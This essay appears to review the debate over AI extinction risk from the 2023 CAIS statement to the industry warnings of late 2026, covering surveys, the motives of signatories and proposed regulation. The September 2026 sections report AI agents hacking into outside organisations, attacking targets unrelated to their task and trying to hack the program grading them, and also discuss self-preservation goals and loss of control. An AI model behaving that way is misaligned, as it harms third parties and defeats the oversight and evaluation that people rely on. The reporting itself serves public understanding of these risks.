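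Hendrycks replied that present and future risks "shouldn't be viewed antagonistically", because work on today's problems can help with tomorrow's. That is plausible for some problems. For example, a method for explaining why a system rejected a job applicant might also help reveal what a more dangerous system is doing. Many researchers worried about both. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening inequality.

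But Hendrycks was answering a slightly different question, since two problems can have related solutions and still compete for money and time. Nature's editors thought these two did compete, and in a June 2023 editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, they told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

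The best test of the distraction claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

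Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the sceptics were right, it should also have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed those ratings, compared with reading none.

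| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, since if enough are tested, a few will look significant by chance. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

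This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make readers care less about bias or job losses, but it cannot settle the argument about lawmakers and editors. A participant can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one day fewer for facial recognition, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The participants also saw the headlines only once, whereas politicians hear from lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, reaches much the same judgement, that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

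Some lawmakers were alert to the danger of distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee responsible also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. It therefore considered both kinds of risk, though one committee proves little about governments in general.

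### The people selling the technology

Hare made her objection in a BBC News television segment, *AI could lead to extinction, experts warn*. She noted that the signatories did not explain what they were doing to stop the risks, and that they were still building the technology and seeking billions in investment. "So, that's not really a mitigation strategy, is it?" she said. She added that the companies could carry on making money if nobody talked about the harm happening now. She called the signatories serious people and wanted the public to think about both kinds of risk.

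The presenter repeated her point to his guests, asking whether people who were so worried should just stop. One guest then suggested that regulators bring in experts from the commercial AI industry, because governments lacked the knowledge. This was a sensible way to get expertise, but other critics feared that arrangement.

Those critics suspected the two motives the Los Angeles Times had raised, marketing and influence over the law. An essay in Undark argued that AI scientists could easily show that their work was important if the public believed AI could end human existence. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the technology journalist Natasha Lomas observed that the statement pressed policymakers to focus on mitigating risk and did not ask for a pause, while OpenAI was funding projects on how to steer AI democratically. LeCun was harsher in Paris, saying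 that companies backing licences for large models wanted to crush open-source competitors and smaller start-ups.

Kahn pointed out that Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, had bet heavily on open-source models. He also described an essay from the same month by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sorted the people warning about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms he took from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it got rid of legal competition. Andreessen meant to attack both groups, but the analogy is awkward for him because you can't judge whether alcohol is harmful from a bootlegger's profits.

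A signatory's financial interest likewise does not make the warning false, but it does affect how far people should take the signatory's word for it. The statement offered little else to go on, so it was fair to question the signatories' motives.

The commercial explanation cannot account for everyone who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, even if it is right about some executives. Most of the academics who signed had no chatbot to sell, and Hinton had just left Google.

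Two of the surveys also offer some evidence against the idea that commercial interest generally encourages talk of catastrophe, because they found people in industry less alarmed than others. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field's industry respondents, of whom there were fewer than 20, agreed more strongly than his academics that people overstate catastrophic risks. Neither survey looked separately at chief executives, who have more to gain from publicity and regulation than their staff do.

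LeCun and others still make this accusation. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026, when business leaders were predicting mass job losses, he told people not to listen to chief executives because they had a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He now has an interest of his own, since his company stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models. When an Anthropic researcher warned of extinction in September 2026, weeks before the company's planned stock market flotation, many people called the warning fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

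Hare's own version is harder to answer because it applies even if the executives are sincere. A chief executive who believes AI might kill everyone and keeps building it has more to explain than one who is only advertising. The usual defence is that less careful rivals would carry on regardless. That may be true, but it is a reason to want binding rules for everyone, and the one-sentence statement the executives signed contained no call for them.

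## From the statement to the warnings of 2026

Rishi Sunak did more about the risk than his reassuring words to the BBC suggested. Within ten days he announced an international summit on AI safety, and in a speech that October he quoted the CAIS statement in full. He also told his audience not to lose sleep over the risk yet and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The word "extinction" does not appear in the declaration. Some of the largest AI companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no law required them to.

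Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to do Britain's share of that testing. It could examine a model and publish what it found, but it could not stop a company from releasing one. Labour, which had since replaced Sunak's government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies loss of control, although its new name sounded like a retreat from the concerns of Bletchley. The issues it dropped were closer to the unfair automated decisions that Renieris had complained about to the BBC.

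Sunak had not passed a law on advanced AI when he lost the 2024 election. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and said he would give the money to charity.

OpenAI's idea of an agency like the IAEA has made much less progress. In October 2023 Hassabis suggested building one gradually, starting with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, then adding a shared research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day an inspectorate. Only the scientific panel exists in any form. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, and the United Nations created its own scientific panel in 2025. Neither has the power to inspect a laboratory. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of scientists including Bengio again asked for a new international body and warned that loss of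 control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity".

### The signatories go separate ways

In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, went further than the statement. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if they caused a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

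By May 2025, Altman had moved further from his 2023 position. He had asked a Senate committee for government licences two years earlier, but now told another that requiring companies to get official approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Hinton and Hassabis both won Nobel Prizes in October 2024. That December, Hinton became more specific about the risk, telling BBC radio that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the same range but also quotes his remark to CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

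Bengio's tone has changed more than Hinton's. In early May 2023 he still told reporters that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and that he himself was "more on the optimistic side", according to Fortune (2023). In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. He had wanted to ban goal-seeking systems two years earlier, and LawZero tries to avoid them through engineering. In May 2026 Fortune published his warning that very intelligent machines with "their own preservation goals" would be like a competitor to humanity. He had said the same to the Wall Street Journal the previous October, and self-preservation had been one of his four routes to danger in 2023.

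Hinton and Bengio also signed a second call from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. The Daily Beast reported that it demanded a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. This was a shift for Hinton, who had opposed a halt in 2023, although a ban on superintelligence would not affect most present AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. The Decoder pointed out that the institute's first letter had made headlines without affecting the pace of the industry.

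When asked in September 2025 how likely AI was to end in disaster, Amodei gave a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly", in a clip reproduced by Windows Central. The Washington Times (2026) took this figure, which is not an estimate of extinction, to cover severe job disruption and dangerous misuse as well as loss of control.

In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked between 2023 and 2024, and complained that it was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He had signed the CAIS statement himself in 2023. He thought the mood had since swung too far the other way, however, and that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

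### September 2026

Events that summer made the loss-of-control scenarios easier to picture. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had together broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in August. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

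Early in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence kept rising rapidly. Altman, who had given senators a similar warning in 2023, now said that dealing with its risks "could go very wrong".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In a post on X he said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives softened their language in public. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

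Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

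Many of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey had answered 10% or more, so Hubinger's number was not extreme for the field. His claim was narrower than theirs, though, because it covered only the death of all humans, and within ten years. Unlike most of them, he was also responsible for preventing that outcome at a leading company. The admission that there was no plan is easier to assess than the percentage, and probably matters more.

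Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026), added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Outsiders cannot check his claim, and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were generally less alarmed than others. Both could be true if the people who run safety teams, or who see unreleased models, differ from the rest of the industry.

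Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, also expressed support. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His assessment went further than Axios' summary of the warnings, that nobody was describing an imminent threat.

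Others were unpersuaded, or angry. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport titled his reply *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That is a fair reason to distrust confident dates from insiders, but a weaker reply to Hubinger, who had given odds over ten years.

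On 13 September, President Trump played down the need for checks on AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary. The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the AP reported. Timothy Noah thought Trump was a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. By early November, Trump was saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

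### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This disaster would be far smaller than the one Hubinger had described, and the period Amodei gave does not end until September 2027.

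He proposed three steps:

- every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

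Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. He added in a post that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right". Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Hassabis also backed the call, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya saw the call as a plan to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Dave Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be sincere, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he doubted that the industry should police itself,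 least of all under the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Amodei partly conceded Karpf's point on 30 November. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," he wrote in a second essay, because a single defector could put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wanted from Congress:

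- a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing, with government power to block a release or a training run;
- evaluators inside every frontier company;
- a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- control over how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He suggested that the speed limit be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, but it applies after every model. The company also postponed its next training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

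In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposed a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wanted one as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought a US slowdown would probably not be enough without an international deal. So far Washington and Beijing have got as far as a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

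*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pleaded for strict limits on the same day it did. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a Columbia professor told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

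The three company heads have therefore warned of extinction, or something near it, for three and a half years while building stronger and stronger systems. On one reading, the warnings have required little sacrifice. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a sentence that committed them to nothing, two of their companies fought the California bill, and all three kept competing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety by leading on capability makes its competitors develop AI faster too.

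On the other reading, the usual defence about less careful rivals holds, and a worried chief executive does most good by asking for rules that bind everyone. Amodei's explanation of his earlier conduct partly supports this. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone much, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is surprisingly close to what Narayanan had told the BBC about the weakness of AI at the time. The argument is also convenient for a company that sells the models, since it implies that someone had to build dangerous models before anyone could learn to make them safe.

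The second reading fits the company heads' conduct better in 2026 than it did before. They have now asked for limits that would disadvantage their own companies, and OpenAI said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But when legislators proposed a specific bill in 2024, Anthropic was the only one of their companies that came close to supporting it.

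### The warning in the news again

Veiga's AP report of 14 September, which other outlets reprinted, introduced a general audience to a warning from inside the industry, as the BBC report did in 2023. The BBC also reported Hubinger's estimate.

| | BBC, May 2023 | AP, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Chris Vallance, technology reporter | Alex Veiga, business writer |
| Headline | AI could lead to extinction | New warnings revive a long-running debate |
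| Main voices of warning | The CAIS signatories, Hendrycks | Amodei, Coxon |
| Probability and period | None | 10% within a decade |
| Named sceptics | LeCun, Narayanan, Renieris | None |
| AI escaping human control | Not among the four risks listed | One of two main dangers, with recent incidents |

Veiga credited the 10% figure to Coxon, but Axios, Fortune and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) all attributed it to Hubinger, who had said "more than" 10%. Veiga also wrote that two former Anthropic safety researchers had spoken out. This is a poor description, because Coxon worked on pre-training, and Hubinger and Marks had not left Anthropic.

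The AP report was better than the BBC's at explaining how a catastrophe might happen. Veiga mentioned lethal pathogens, governments manipulated into war, and attacks on food, energy and communications networks. But unlike the BBC's report, it included no sceptics and no complaints about biased decisions or inequality. Instead, Veiga asked how reasonable the fears were and answered "No one knows". He cited the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of some relevant abilities but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. Trump, mentioned in the last paragraph, was the closest the AP report had to an opponent.

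Veiga also recalled the 2023 statement. He gave a better count of its signatories than the BBC did, but he misquoted it, writing "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" and leaving out "other societal-scale risks such as". The omitted words placed AI in a broad class of large dangers. Without them, the sentence sounds more like a claim that the three are equally dangerous.
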